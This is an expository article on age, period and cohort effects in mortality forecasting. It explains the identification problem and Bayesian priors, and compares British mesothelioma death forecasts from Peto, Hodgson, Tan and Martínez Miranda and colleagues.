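# Cohort effects in mortality forecasting: when birth-year trends improve predictions

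## What is a cohort effect, and what can it add to a mortality forecast?

A mortality forecast estimates a population's future death rates, usually by age and sex. Governments need such forecasts to plan pensions and health care, and insurers need them to price annuities and life cover. Janssen (2018) notes in *Advances in mortality forecasting* that a number of countries now link retirement ages or pension payments directly to life expectancy, so forecast errors in those countries soon affect their budgets.

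Most mortality forecasters measure how death rates at each age have changed from one calendar year to the next and assume the trend will continue. Some also include year of birth. Demographers call everyone born in the same year a cohort, and a cohort effect is a higher or lower risk of death that these people carry with them as they age. If such effects are real and lasting, a cohort's past death rates contain information about its future ones that trends by age and calendar year miss. It is less clear whether including year of birth improves forecasts in practice.

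### Death rates and the Lexis diagram

A mortality forecast starts from a table of death rates by age and calendar year. For each age x and year t, a statistical office counts the deaths and estimates the exposure, which is the total years that people of that age lived during that year. The death rate is deaths divided by exposure. *Bayesian mortality forecasting with a Conway–Maxwell–Poisson specification* (Wong and Valdez, 2026), for example, uses data for men in England and Wales at single ages from 0 to 99 in the years 1961 to 2002, which gives a table of 4,200 death rates in 100 rows and 42 columns.

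The Lexis diagram, named after the economist Wilhelm Lexis, plots this table with calendar time on the horizontal axis and age on the vertical axis. Each year, a person moves one step to the right and one step up. People born in 1929, for example, were aged 1 in 1930 and 71 in 2000. A calendar year is therefore a column, an age is a row, and a birth cohort is a diagonal. The England and Wales table has 141 diagonals. The longest have 42 cells, and the two at the corners have one cell each.

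Birth year is approximately calendar year minus age, or c = t − x. A man who died at 60 in 2000 was born in 1940 if he had already had his birthday that year, and in 1939 if he had not, so each square of the age-by-year grid mixes two birth years. Where the records allow it, demographers cut each square along its diagonal into two "Lexis triangles", one per birth year. *Forecasting Fertility with Parametric Mixture Models* (2019) uses birth records that the Human Fertility Database has split this way. Mortality forecasters usually leave the squares whole and accept the imprecision.

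### Age, period and cohort effects

An age effect is the part of a death rate that depends on age. An eighty-year-old is far more likely to die within the year than a thirty-year-old, and this was also true in 1950.

A period effect is a change in a given calendar year that affects people of all ages, such as a new treatment or an epidemic like COVID-19. The effect can last beyond the year in which it began. *The long shadow of pandemic* (2026), for example, treats the 2020 jump in mortality as a shock that fades over the following years.

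A cohort effect can arise when a generation of men takes up smoking at twenty because everyone around them smokes. The habit, or at least the damage, stays with them, so their death rates at both fifty and seventy are higher than those of men born twenty years later at the same ages. On a Lexis diagram, which plots age against calendar year, the excess mortality runs along the diagonal.

Hunt and Blake (2021), in *On the Structure and Classification of Mortality Models*, warn that "cohort effect" is largely a descriptive term and that the evidence for causes acting over a whole life is inconclusive. For example, an epidemic might kill the frailest infants and leave a hardier generation, but the results of such natural experiments have been unclear. Some researchers suspect that apparent cohort effects are only badly modelled age and period effects.

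There is nonetheless good evidence of a pattern by year of birth among men in England and Wales. When Wong and Valdez fitted a model with only age and calendar year to these men's mortality, 27% of the age-year cells had errors so large that chance alone should produce them in only 5%. Many of these cells lay along the diagonal for births around 1920. Adding a cohort term reduced the share to 11%. These results don't establish what caused the pattern.

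### The models and their formulas

Forecasters nearly always model the logarithm of the death rate. Effects that add up on the log scale multiply on the ordinary scale, so a cohort effect of 0.1 means a death rate about 10.5% higher at every age. The age-period-cohort model has one term for each kind of effect:

log rate = a_x + k_t + g_c, with c = t − x

Here a_x is the age effect at age x, k_t is the period effect in year t, and g_c is the cohort effect for people born in year c. Because c equals t minus x, one can shift a straight-line trend among the three terms without changing any fitted rate. Statisticians call this the identification problem.

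Leaving out the period term gives the age-cohort model:

log rate = a_x + g_c

In this model, mortality changes over time only through year of birth. It falls because each generation is healthier than the one before it.

The usual benchmark is the Lee-Carter model, which Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published in 1992. It is an age-period model, with no cohort term:

log rate = a_x + b_x k_t

Here a_x is the average log death rate at age x over the years in the data, k_t is the overall level of mortality in year t, and b_x measures how strongly the rate at age x responds to changes in that level. To fix the scale, the b_x must sum to one and the k_t to zero. The b_x matter because death rates have fallen faster at some ages than at others. When Hunt and Blake fitted the model to American men for 1933 to 2007, b_x was far larger below age 20 than at high ages, with a sharp peak at age one.

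Arthur Renshaw and Steven Haberman added a cohort term to Lee-Carter in 2006:

log rate = a_x + b_x k_t + w_x g_c

The new multiplier w_x lets a cohort effect weigh more at some ages than at others. Many modellers set it to 1 at every age. One reason, given by Hunt and Blake, is that with w_x free, the fitted model can raise a generation's risk at some ages and lower it at others, which is not what people usually mean by a cohort effect. Several teams have also reported that estimates from the free version are not robust.

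### From a fitted model to a forecast

Every forecast starts from a jump-off year, the last year of data used to fit the model. With Lee-Carter, the forecaster estimates a_x, b_x and k_t from the data and then sets the ages aside. The yearly values of k_t form a single series, and the forecaster extends that series. Booth and Tickle, in *Mortality Modelling and Forecasting*, report that almost all applications use a random walk with drift:

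k_t = k_(t−1) + d + e_t

The drift d is the average yearly change in k_t in the past, and e_t is a random error. The central forecast h years ahead is the last k plus h times d. Putting this value into the formula, with a_x and b_x unchanged, gives a death rate for every age. Suppose that k_t has fallen by 2 a year and that b_x at age 70 is 0.01. The log death rate at 70 then falls by 0.02 a year, and after ten years the rate is about 18% lower. Once a_x, b_x and k_t have been estimated, the central forecast depends on only one more number, d. This simplicity is much of the method's appeal, and Janssen notes that the method does relatively well where past trends have been linear.

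An age-cohort forecast, by contrast, doesn't need to extrapolate anything in a case like this one, where the jump-off year is 2007 and the forecaster wants the 2020 death rate of people born in 1960, who will then be 60. The forecaster adds a_60, known from older generations who have already passed through that age, to g_1960, known from this cohort's mortality up to age 47. This assumes that the cohort's relative risk stays constant after it is measured.

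A forecaster using a model with age, period and cohort terms still has to extrapolate the period effect. Kuang, Nielsen and Nielsen show in *Forecasting with the age-period-cohort model and the extended chain-ladder model* that, for cohorts already in the data, this is the only effect that needs extrapolating, because the age and cohort effects have already been estimated. The same holds for Renshaw-Haberman. Adding a cohort term to Lee-Carter therefore changes what k_t has to account for, but the forecaster must still project k_t.

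Bent Nielsen's package for these models in the statistical language R follows the same logic. The age-cohort routine in R Documentation's *apc.forecast.ac* has no setting for extrapolation. The age-period routine in R Documentation's *apc.forecast.ap* and the three-term routine in R Documentation's *apc.forecast.apc* both require the user to choose an extrapolation method. In the three-term routine, the user can continue the latest yearly change in the period effect, continue its average yearly change, or follow a straight line fitted through all its past values. These options can give quite different forecasts when the last few years were unusual.

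| Model | Log death rate | To extrapolate for cohorts with data | To extrapolate for cohorts without data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee-Carter | a_x + b_x k_t | k_t | k_t |
| Age-cohort | a_x + g_c | nothing | g_c |
| Age-period-cohort | a_x + k_t + g_c | k_t | k_t and g_c |
| Renshaw-Haberman | a_x + b_x k_t + w_x g_c | k_t | k_t and g_c |

### Observed cohorts and new cohorts

On a Lexis diagram, a vertical line at the jump-off year separates the data on the left from the forecast on the right. In *Inference and forecasting in the age-period-cohort model with unknown exposure*, Martínez Miranda, Nielsen and Nielsen (2014) forecast deaths from mesothelioma, an asbestos cancer and the clearest case for forecasting by year of birth, using data for ages 25 to 89 up to 2007. The youngest people in the data were 25 in 2007, so they were born in 1982. In the forecast region, this cohort's diagonal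 runs from age 26 in 2008 to age 89 in 2071 and divides the region into two triangles of equal size.

The upper triangle, including the diagonal, covers observed cohorts, which are birth years with at least some data before the jump-off year. In 2008 it includes every age from 26 up, and it shrinks to a single age in 2071. The lower triangle covers new cohorts, which have no data. It starts with only age 25 in 2008 and gains one age each year.

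New cohorts seem to matter little in a forecast of ordinary length, since over twenty years they fill only 210 of the 1,300 cells, all at ages where few people die. They matter more in a forecast of early adulthood, ages 25 to 44, because by 2027 everyone in that age range belongs to a new cohort. Starting the data at age 0 would make these observed cohorts, but the only deaths observed would be in childhood and youth, and those may have little to do with what kills people at 35.

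For new cohorts the forecaster has to guess g_c. One way is to treat the cohort effects as a time series. Wong and Valdez assume that each change from one birth year to the next is a fraction of the previous change, plus noise. If the last estimated change was 0.02 and the fraction is one half, the next forecast changes are 0.01, 0.005 and so on, and the effect levels off 0.02 above its last estimate. Hunt and Blake's description of a plausible cohort effect suggests a different path. They expect cohort effects to be small, to resemble those of neighbouring birth years, and ideally to drift back towards an average of zero, since whatever affected one generation should not affect its grandchildren. Outside knowledge sometimes determines the forecast, as when a law has removed the hazard before a generation reaches working age.

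The case for a cohort term rests mainly on the upper triangle. Booth and Tickle report unusually low adult mortality among people born in the United Kingdom between 1925 and 1945, who were 55 to 75 in 2000. As they replaced less healthy generations at those ages, death rates there would have fallen fast. A forecaster using Lee-Carter would attribute the fall to the ages themselves and project more of it for whoever turned 55 next. A forecaster with a cohort term would move the advantage up the diagonal, to ages 70 to 90 in 2015. The total improvement might be similar in the two forecasts, but it would reach different people, which matters to a pension fund. Booth and Tickle also report that tests by the Continuous Mortality Investigation, the British actuaries' research body, showed Lee-Carter forecasts going out of date quickly, at least in part because the model ignored cohort effects.

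All this depends on good estimates of g_c, which are worst for the youngest observed cohorts. The last birth year in a data set has only one observation, so the cohort term can fit it perfectly, whatever its value. Hunt and Blake describe the problem this causes when the data start at birth. Infant mortality has changed differently over time from mortality at other ages, so a simple age-period structure fits it poorly, and the fitting procedure uses the cohort parameters to compensate. For recent birth years, where infancy is a large part of the record, this compensation can dominate the estimate, and the forecast then applies it to adult ages as if it were a lasting trait of the generation. If the forecaster extends the cohort effects as a time series, the projections for all new cohorts also start from these unreliable values.

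### Why fit is not enough

Booth and Tickle advise against choosing the model that matches past data most closely, particularly for long forecasts, because errors within the data are a poor guide to errors beyond it. A cohort term adds a parameter for nearly every diagonal, 141 of them in the England and Wales table, and extra parameters improve the fit even when they only capture noise. A model can also describe the past correctly and still forecast badly. Booth and Tickle mention several studies in which death rates needed a quadratic or more complicated curve in time for a satisfactory fit, but the same curves produced implausible values when projected forward.

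The remedy is an out-of-sample test: fit the model to earlier years, forecast later years, and compare the forecasts with what happened. Wong and Valdez fitted their models to 1961–2002 and held back 2003–2021. *The long shadow of pandemic* uses a much shorter test, with a model fitted up to 2023 and scored on 2024. It reports two common measures: the root mean squared error of the log death rates, which gives large errors extra weight, and the average percentage error of the rates themselves. Because the result of a single test can depend on whether the jump-off year happened to be favourable, some researchers repeat the test with a moving window of data, as in *Forecasting sub-population mortality using credibility theory* (2025).

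The length of the test matters a good deal for cohort terms. In one year each generation ages by only a year, so models with and without the term will usually give similar forecasts. Over nineteen years a generation ages from, say, 60 to 79, and a lasting difference in risk has time to show. The mix of cohorts also matters, and in Wong and Valdez's held-back years only 190 of the 1,900 age-by-year cells belong to new cohorts, all of them below age 19. A good overall score in such a test is evidence about observed cohorts, but it is almost no evidence of how well anyone can predict the effects of new ones.

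Users want a forecast to be stable as well as accurate, meaning that it changes little when a year of data is added or the fitting window is moved. A ministry that uses a forecast to set the retirement age will not want the figure for 2050 to jump at each update. Stability is not enough by itself, because a forecast that is never revised is perfectly stable but can still be badly wrong. It also can't be assumed. Janssen cites work by Lenny Stoeldraijer and colleagues in which the choice of historical period could change the result more than the choice of extrapolation method, and Booth and Tickle wrote that the stability of the Renshaw-Haberman model still had to be fully tested.

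Accuracy and stability can also conflict. In a later study that Janssen summarises, Stoeldraijer and colleagues compared six ways of choosing the starting rates for Lee-Carter forecasts of life expectancy at 65 in eight European countries. Starting from the last observed year gave the most accurate forecast in most of the countries, while an average of several years gave the most stable one.

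## Why can the data not separate the three trends, and when does that change the forecast?

Suppose that death rates at every age have fallen by 2% a year for decades. Steady medical progress could explain this by lowering everyone's risk a little each year. So could a steady improvement from one generation to the next, provided the age effects have the right shape. Both explanations can give exactly the same death rate for every age and year, so more data of the same kind won't help a forecaster choose between them. The choice can still make a large difference to the forecast.

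### Moving a slope between the effects

Take the age-period-cohort model, log rate = a_x + k_t + g_c, and choose any number d. Add d·x to the age effects, subtract d·t from the period effects and add d·c to the cohort effects. The log rate at age x in year t then changes by

d·x − d·t + d·c = d·(x − t + c) = 0

because c = t − x. Every fitted rate stays the same, whatever the value of d. With d = 0.02, for example, period effects that were flat now fall by 0.02 a year, and cohort effects that were flat now rise by 0.02 per birth year.

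To get a single answer from fitting software, modellers usually impose a constraint that fixes d. Hunt and Blake (2020), in *Identifiability in Age/Period/Cohort Mortality Models*, describe a common one, which requires the cohort effects to have no overall linear trend. They stress that this is the modeller's choice, not a finding. Modellers who use this constraint can still get different estimates, because some count each birth year once and others weight it by the number of cells it appears in. Both methods give the same fitted rates.

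The problem matters in practice because log death rates rise almost linearly with age in later life, and period effects have often fallen almost linearly with time. Kuang, Nielsen and Nielsen (2008), in *Identification of the age-period-cohort model and the extended chain-ladder model*, point out that a plot of one set of effects can slope up or down depending on d. A chart of falling cohort effects is therefore not, by itself, evidence that later generations were healthier.

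### What the data do determine

The data determine the fitted rates and anything calculated from them, including two sums of slopes. At a fixed age, the log rate changes each year by the period slope plus the cohort slope, because each new year brings a new cohort to that age. Within one cohort, it changes each year by the age slope plus the period slope. A forecaster can estimate both sums, but not the three individual slopes.

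The data also determine where each set of effects bends. Statisticians measure this with second differences. For the cohort effects, the second difference at birth year c is

Δ²g_c = (g_c − g_(c−1)) − (g_(c−1) − g_(c−2))

which is the latest change minus the one before. A straight line changes by the same amount at every step, so its second differences are zero, and adding one to the cohort effects leaves Δ²g_c as it was.

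Martínez Miranda and colleagues show how to obtain a second difference from four neighbouring cells. For example, using ages 39 and 40 in 2010 and 2011, the change in the log rate at 39 minus the change at 40 equals Δ²g for people born in 1972. The age effects cancel because each change compares people of the same age, and the period effects cancel because both changes span the same two years. This leaves the step from the 1970 to the 1971 cohort subtracted from the step from 1971 to 1972. From such differences we can tell that one generation had higher mortality than a straight line through its neighbours would predict, but not whether the line itself rises or falls.

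Kuang and colleagues use these quantities to rewrite the whole model, in what they call its canonical parametrisation. For a table of ages by calendar years, it takes this form:

log rate = m + u·(x − X) + v·(t − S) + A_x + K_t + G_c

Here m is the log rate at the highest age, X, in the first year, S. The slope u is the difference in log rate between the two highest ages in that year, and v is the change in log rate at the highest age from the first year to the second. A_x, K_t and G_c are curves built only by summing second differences twice. The slopes u and v describe the whole table, so the modeller never has to divide them among age, period and cohort.

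This removes only three numbers from the model for the mesothelioma table. The table covers 65 ages, 41 years and 105 birth years, so the ordinary model has 65 + 41 + 105 = 211 effects. The canonical version has one level, two slopes and 205 second differences, or 208 numbers. One of the three surplus numbers is the slope d. The other two are constants, because a modeller can raise all the age effects and lower all the period or cohort effects by the same amount.

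Data published in five-year age groups for single calendar years leave more than a slope undetermined. Moving up one age group shifts the birth year by five, so a pattern that repeats every five birth years looks exactly like one that repeats every five calendar years. *Using smoothing splines to resolve the curvature identifiability problem in age-period-cohort models* (2021) shows that such data do not determine even the second differences of the period and cohort effects.

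More elaborate models can have a similar problem. In a model that Plat published in 2009, one of the period terms multiplies age. Because (t − x)² = t² − 2xt + x², a modeller can move a quadratic curve out of the cohort effects and into the other terms. Hunt and Blake conclude that the model needs one more constraint than Plat gave it. Without that constraint, the split between the cohort effects and the other terms depends on details of the fitting program, such as its starting values. Adding a cohort term to Lee-Carter creates no exact problem of this kind, because the b_x can take any shape. However, Hunt and Blake note that some changes to the effects may leave the fitted rates almost the same.

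### Identical fits, different forecasts

Return to data for ages 25 to 89 with a jump-off year of 2007, so that the last observed cohort was born in 1982. Suppose that the death rate at age 25 was 100 per 100,000 in 2007 and that rates at all ages had been falling by 2% a year. Here are two versions of the same fitted model:

- **Version A:** the period effects fall by 0.02 a year and the cohort effects are flat.
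- **Version B:** the period effects fall by 0.04 a year, the cohort effects rise by 0.02 per birth year, and the age effects contain an extra 0.02·x.

Version B is version A with d = 0.02, so both fit the past identically.

The forecaster now extends the period trend and, having no data on new cohorts, holds their effect at its 1982 value. People born in 1992, ten years after the last observed cohort, turn 25 in 2017. With version A, the log rate at that age falls by 0.2 over the ten years, giving a forecast of 82 per 100,000. With version B, it falls by 0.4, giving a forecast of 67, which is 18% lower because exp(−0.2) = 0.82. The gap stays at 18% as this cohort ages, but it is 33% for people born in 2002.

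The steep period decline in version B fits the past only because rising cohort effects cancel half of it. The forecaster continued the decline but assumed that cohort effects would stop rising. If both trends continue in a straight line, the 1992 cohort effect is 0.2 above the 1982 one, and version B also gives 82.

The two versions give the same forecast for observed cohorts as long as the forecaster continues the period trend. If the forecaster held the period effect at its 2007 value, version A would give constant death rates at each age, while version B would give rates that rise by 2% a year because each cohort reaching that age would have a higher cohort effect than the one before.

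### Extrapolating without the arbitrary slope

Hunt and Blake propose a simple rule: if two sets of effects give the same fitted rates for the past, they should also give the same forecast. In their paper on forecasting, Kuang and colleagues prove which methods obey it. If T is the jump-off year, the forecast of the period effect h years ahead must have the form

k_T + h·(k_T − k_(T−1)) + a quantity that depends only on second differences

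If someone adds a straight line to the past effects, a method of this form continues the line into the future, where it cancels against the lines in the other effects. *Identification and Forecasting in Mortality Models* (Nielsen and Nielsen, 2014) extends the result to forecasts that need new cohort effects as well as new period effects.

| Way of extending the effects | Does it preserve a straight line? |
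|---|---|
| Hold the last value (random walk without drift) | No |
| Use the average of past values | No |
| Return gradually to a fixed average | No |
| Random walk with drift | Yes |
| Continue a fitted straight line | Yes |
| Return gradually to a fitted straight line | Yes |
| Continue the latest yearly change | Yes |

Period effects seldom make the forecast depend on the choice of constraints, because most forecasters already use a random walk with drift. Currie (2020), in *Constraints, the identifiability problem and the forecasting of mortality*, shows that the forecast does not depend on the constraints for a wide class of standard time-series models, provided that the modeller works with first or second differences and estimates their mean. This holds even when the modeller smooths some of the terms.

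Forecasters are more likely to break the rule when they project new cohorts. Wong and Valdez's method of shrinking changes would break it in a plain age-period-cohort model. If each change were half the previous one, the cohort effects in version B would level off 0.02 above their 1982 value, and the forecast for the 1992 cohort would still be 16% below version A's. Letting cohort effects drift back to zero causes the same problem, because the constraint determines how far from zero the last fitted effects are. Hunt and Blake say such errors arise because modellers usually fit the model under a constraint and then choose a time-series method as if the fitted effects were known facts. They recommend first working out which features of the effects come from the constraint, then choosing a method whose forecasts don't depend on those features.

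The damage is confined to ages that new cohorts have reached, which in a twenty-year forecast include early adulthood but not old age.

The three options for extending the period effect in Nielsen's R package all preserve straight lines, but they can still give different forecasts. Kuang and colleagues, drawing on work in econometrics, suggest that a fitted line tends to do better while the old trend lasts, and that methods based on differences do better when the trend breaks. For cohort effects, the latest change depends on the two youngest cohorts, which have only one and two observations. The average change is no safer, because it equals the last effect minus the first, divided by the number of steps, and each of those two effects is estimated from a single cell. A line fitted to the well-observed birth years avoids this problem.

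A forecaster may also have reasons from outside the data to expect new cohorts to differ from the trend, and Nielsen and Nielsen allow for that. But "no further change after the 1982 cohort" has a definite meaning only once someone has chosen the cohort slope, so the forecaster should openly justify that choice.

### Dropping the period term

In the age-cohort model, log rate = a_x + g_c, the data determine both the age slope and the cohort slope. Adding d·x to the age effects and d·c to the cohort effects changes the log rate by d·t, and the model has no period term to cancel that change.

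This approach assumes that calendar time has no effect of its own, not even a steady one. In the example, the modeller would have to attribute the whole 2% annual fall to healthier generations, with cohort effects that fall by 0.02 per birth year. This version fits the past as well as A and B and gives the same forecast for observed cohorts. But if the modeller holds new cohorts at the 1982 value, the forecast death rate at age 25 stays at 100 per 100,000 permanently.

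Modellers can test only part of the assumption, usually by comparing the fit of the age-cohort model with that of the full model. For Martínez Miranda and colleagues' table of 41 years, this test has 39 degrees of freedom, one for each second difference of the period effects. It can detect curvature in the period effects but not a linear slope, so in the example the age-cohort model would pass even if medical progress had caused the entire decline. Modellers have to justify a period slope of zero with evidence from outside the death rates. They can do this for asbestos deaths because historians of industry know roughly when each generation was exposed.

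Lee-Carter forecasts depend on the opposite assumption, a cohort slope of zero.

### Bayesian priors

A Bayesian modeller combines the data with a prior, a probability distribution over the values considered plausible before anyone looks at the data. With a prior on every age, period and cohort effect, the computation gives a single answer and seems to need no constraint. Lam and Wang (2021), in *Random cohort effects and age groups dependency structure for mortality modelling*, present this as an advantage of their model, which treats the cohort effects as random draws. They report more accurate forecasts for several developed countries than from an established model with constrained cohort effects.

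Nielsen and Nielsen object that the prior has merely taken over the job of the constraint. Call the part of the effects that the data determine ξ, and the arbitrary part λ. The fit depends only on ξ, so

p(λ | ξ, data) = p(λ | ξ)

Once ξ is known, the data add nothing to what the modeller assumed about λ. Two researchers whose priors differ only in that assumption will report the same fit but may publish different forecasts. The problem is also easier to miss in a Bayesian analysis, because the computation runs normally, whereas conventional fitting usually alerts the researcher. The objection applies to Lam and Wang's model, because a slope added to the cohort effects can still be offset by changing the intercept and time trend for each age. Their gain in accuracy may be real, but it is not evidence that the data determined the slope.

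Matsumoto (2023), in *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis*, shows that the usual priors also push the cohort slope towards zero, because a table has more cohorts than ages or years. With 10 ages and 10 periods there are 19 cohorts. A prior that pulls every effect towards zero penalises the sum of the squared effects. A slope s adds 570s² to that sum if it lies in the cohort effects, but only 82.5s² if it lies in the age or period effects. If the true trend is a pure cohort slope, the prior variances are equal and the data have no bends, the estimate keeps only 22% of the slope in the cohort effects and moves the rest into age and period. A random-walk prior, which smooths the effects by penalising differences between neighbouring ones, keeps 50%.

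Matsumoto also simulated 13 combinations of slopes. The random-walk prior recovered the true effects well in 10 of them, and priors that pull each effect towards zero did so in 4. This comparison probably favours the random walk too much, because Matsumoto added zigzags to all the effects that had slopes and only to those. The zigzags provided a clue to where the slopes belonged, which real data may not contain.

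Bayesians can avoid most of the difficulty by placing priors on the second differences, the level and the two slopes of the table, all of which the data can revise. Carlo Berzuini and David Clayton did much of this in 1994. They gave the second differences normal priors with mean zero and drew future ones from the same distributions, which preserves straight lines. Nielsen and Nielsen find that some arbitrariness remains, because Berzuini and Clayton put separate priors on the level and slope of each effect. Putting priors on the level and slopes of the table instead would remove it. Hunt and Blake (2018) likewise aimed to keep the constraints from affecting projections that include cohort effects.

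With second-difference priors, however, uncertainty grows very quickly. If each new second difference has variance σ², these shocks alone give the effect ten steps ahead a variance of 385σ², compared with 10σ² for a random walk whose yearly shocks have the same variance. The interval for a cohort born ten years after the last observed one may therefore be too wide to be of much use.

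## How well have birth-cohort models forecast mesothelioma deaths in Britain?

Mesothelioma is a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, and asbestos causes nearly all cases. Researchers have been forecasting British deaths from it for over thirty years, long enough to compare several forecasts with actual deaths. The disease suits an age-cohort model unusually well because the history of asbestos use explains why risk should differ between generations.

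### Why birth year stands in for asbestos exposure

Year of birth is a rough measure of how much asbestos dust a British man breathed, because most men with mesothelioma were exposed at work and the période of heavy use is known. Nobody recorded the doses themselves, or even how many workers were exposed. Industry used asbestos widely from 1950 to 1980, according to *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026*, published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. *A simple benchmark for mesothelioma projection for Great Britain* (Martínez-Miranda, Nielsen and Nielsen, 2016) notes that the government tightened the rules substantially in 1969 and that exposure had fallen a long way by about 1980. A man who was born in 1940 and left school at 15 therefore spent his first 25 working years in the period of heavy use, while a man born in 1965 started work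 as it ended.

Mesothelioma also develops slowly. Hodgson, McElvenny and colleagues (2005), in *The expected burden of mesothelioma mortality in Great Britain*, report that it seldom appears within 15 years of first exposure and often takes more than 60. A change in working conditions therefore has almost no effect on deaths for the next two decades, and most of a man's risk at 70 was settled by the time he was 40.

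Most mesothelioma patients die within a year of diagnosis. Deaths therefore closely follow new cases, and treatment has had little chance to produce a period effect like the one seen in heart disease. Better diagnosis could still produce one, because if doctors began to recognise more cases, recorded deaths would rise at all ages at once.

Some direct evidence supports using birth year as a measure of asbestos dose. HSE describes research showing that the amount of asbestos in people's lungs fell steadily between those born around 1945 and those born around 1965. National mesothelioma rates up to age 50 closely matched this decline across the same birth years. But birth year can't capture everything about exposure. Two generations may have breathed similar amounts of dust at different ages, and this difference mattered a great deal for the forecasts.

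### Forecasts from 1995 to 2010

In *Continuing increase in mesothelioma mortality in Britain* (1995), Peto, Hodgson and colleagues fitted an age-cohort model to death rates from 1968 to 1991 for all men, whether or not they had worked with asbestos. Rates rose steeply with age, in much the same way in every five-year birth cohort. Risk was highest for men born between 1943 and 1948, 21% lower for the next five-year cohort and 52% lower for the one after that. Assuming that these younger men would follow the same age pattern, the researchers forecast a peak of 2,700 to 3,300 male deaths a year around 2020.

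They also considered an extreme alternative, in which better diagnosis had been adding 20% to recorded cases every five years but had now stopped. Under that assumption, the forecast peak fell to 1,300 deaths, around 2010. Attributing part of the rise to better diagnosis instead of to generations at higher risk more than halved the forecast, which shows how the identification problem can affect predictions.

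By the time Hodgson and colleagues had data up to 2001, the age-cohort model was running into trouble. In some of the later cohorts, death rates during the 1990s rose more slowly with age than the model implied. The team replaced the cohort effects with an explicit model of exposure, which works roughly as follows:

1. Assume a curve for the nation's asbestos exposure in each calendar year, rising to a peak in the 1960s and then falling.
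2. Give each age group a weight for how exposed its men were, with the highest weights at working ages.
3. For each past year of a man's life, multiply that year's exposure by his age weight and by a power of the time since then, and add up the results.
4. Choose the curve, the weights and the power so that the resulting risks match the recorded deaths, then apply the risks to official population forecasts.

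As in an age-cohort model, men born in different years have different risks. But how their risk rises with age can also differ, because it depends on how old they were when exposure was heaviest.

Hodgson and colleagues fitted two versions of their model. One assumed that asbestos fibres stay in the lungs permanently, and projected that deaths among men under 90 would peak at 1,846 in 2013. The other assumed that half the fibres clear every 15 years, and projected a peak of 1,983 in 2011. Both versions fitted past deaths equally well. The researchers slightly preferred the version without clearance, mainly because its exposure curve better matched records of asbestos imports.

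In *Projection of mesothelioma mortality in Britain using Bayesian methods*, Tan, Warren and colleagues (2010) refitted a modified version of the no-clearance model to data up to 2006, using Bayesian methods to give each year's forecast a prediction interval. They forecast a peak of 2,038 deaths among all men in 2016, with a 90% interval from 1,928 to 2,156. For men under 90, the forecast peak was 1,990. More than half of the increase over the 2005 forecast came from new official population projections, on which the model relies. Tan and colleagues warn that their intervals leave out uncertainty about exposure after 1978. That uncertainty hardly affects the peak, but it could greatly change the number of deaths in later decades.

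### Forecasting from death counts alone

Martínez Miranda and colleagues took a simpler approach in 2014, after the insurer RSA suggested the problem to them. They used neither exposure nor population figures, only the 31,902 deaths among men aged 25 to 89 up to 2007. In their preferred model, the number of deaths D at age x in year t follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events, with

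log E(D) = a_x + g_c

where E(D) is the expected number of deaths. This is the age-cohort model again, applied to numbers of deaths instead of death rates. The cohort effect now reflects everything that makes one birth year's total higher than another's, including how many men were born, how many worked with asbestos and how heavily it exposed them. The age effect reflects both the slow development of the disease and the number of men still alive at each age to develop it.

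Suppose that men born in 1925 had 40 deaths at age 65 and 60 at age 75, and that other early cohorts had the same ratio. If men born in 1935 had 60 deaths in 2000, at age 65, the forecast for 2010, when they are 75, is 90 deaths. Insurers use a similar calculation, the chain ladder, to estimate future claims on old policies.

The forecaster does not have to guess past exposure or future population, but must assume that men of every generation survive other causes of death in the same pattern. If later generations live longer, more of them will reach the ages at which mesothelioma is common, and the forecast will be somewhat too low at those ages.

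#### The 1966 cut-off

The youngest cohorts were the hardest to forecast. By 2007, men born from 1967 to 1982 had had only 15 mesothelioma deaths, and the 1967 cohort had had none. The model forecasts no deaths ever for a cohort that has had none, but it can forecast a huge number for a cohort with one early death. The data included 52 deaths at ages 25 to 34, or about five for each year of age, and more than 1,000 at each age from 64 to 77. On those figures, one death at 30 implies roughly 200 at 70.

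Martínez Miranda and colleagues therefore forecast deaths only for men born up to 1966. They reasoned that the 1969 regulation should have protected most younger men. They still used the younger cohorts to estimate the model, but excluding them from the estimation made almost no difference.

The cut-off leaves some deaths out of the forecast. At first this hardly matters, since only 45 men born from 1967 to 1988 had died of mesothelioma by 2013. The omission grows with time, and by 2047 the forecast covers only men born from 1958 to 1966.

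#### The intercept correction

Deaths in 2007 were lower than the fitted model implied, so an uncorrected forecast would have started with a jump. Martínez Miranda and colleagues removed it with an intercept correction:

corrected forecast = forecast × (observed deaths in the last year ÷ fitted deaths in the last year)

There were 1,774 deaths in 2007, against a fitted value of about 1,850. The ratio is 0.96, so the correction lowers the forecast for every future year by about 4%. This makes sense if the shortfall is the start of a lasting change, but if it is only chance, the correction carries one year's random error through the whole forecast. It was hard to tell which was the case, because the shortfall was a little under two standard deviations, with one standard deviation being about 43 deaths for random variation in a count of this size.

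With all cohorts in the data included, the correction reduced the forecast peak from 2,220 to 2,125 deaths, with the peak year remaining 2019. The preferred forecast, which also applied the 1966 cut-off, was a peak of 2,094 deaths in 2018, with a 95% interval from 1,978 to 2,210.

Martínez-Miranda and colleagues repeated the forecast in 2016 with data up to 2013. They now predicted a peak of 2,079 deaths in 2017, with an interval from 1,981 to 2,177. This time the model fitted the last year of data almost exactly, so an intercept correction would have raised the peak by only four deaths.

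| Forecast | Data up to | Model | Men covered | Peak deaths a year | Peak year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peto and colleagues | 1991 | Age-cohort, population rates | All | 2,700–3,300 | About 2020 |
| Hodgson and colleagues | 2001 | Exposure, no clearance | Under 90 | 1,846 | 2013 |
| Hodgson and colleagues | 2001 | Exposure, with clearance | Under 90 | 1,983 | 2011 |
| Tan and colleagues | 2006 | Exposure, Bayesian | All | 2,038 | 2016 |
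| Martínez Miranda and colleagues | 2007 | Age-cohort, counts only | 25–89, born by 1966 | 2,094 | 2018 |
| Martínez-Miranda and colleagues | 2013 | Age-cohort, counts only | 25–89, born by 1966 | 2,079 | 2017 |

### Does the model need a period term?

Martínez Miranda and colleagues tested whether calendar year had its own effect by fitting a model with age, period and cohort terms to the data up to 2007, then removing the period term. This removed 39 parameters and raised the deviance, a measure of how badly a model fits, by 56.8. If there were no period effect, chance would produce a rise at least that large only 3.3% of the time (p = 0.033). By the usual 5% standard, this is evidence for a period effect, but it is not strong.

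They dropped the term anyway, arguing that simpler models often forecast better. A forecast from the three-term model had the same shape but was somewhat higher, apparently because the low counts of 2006 and 2007 influenced it less. An intercept correction would have made the two forecasts agree.

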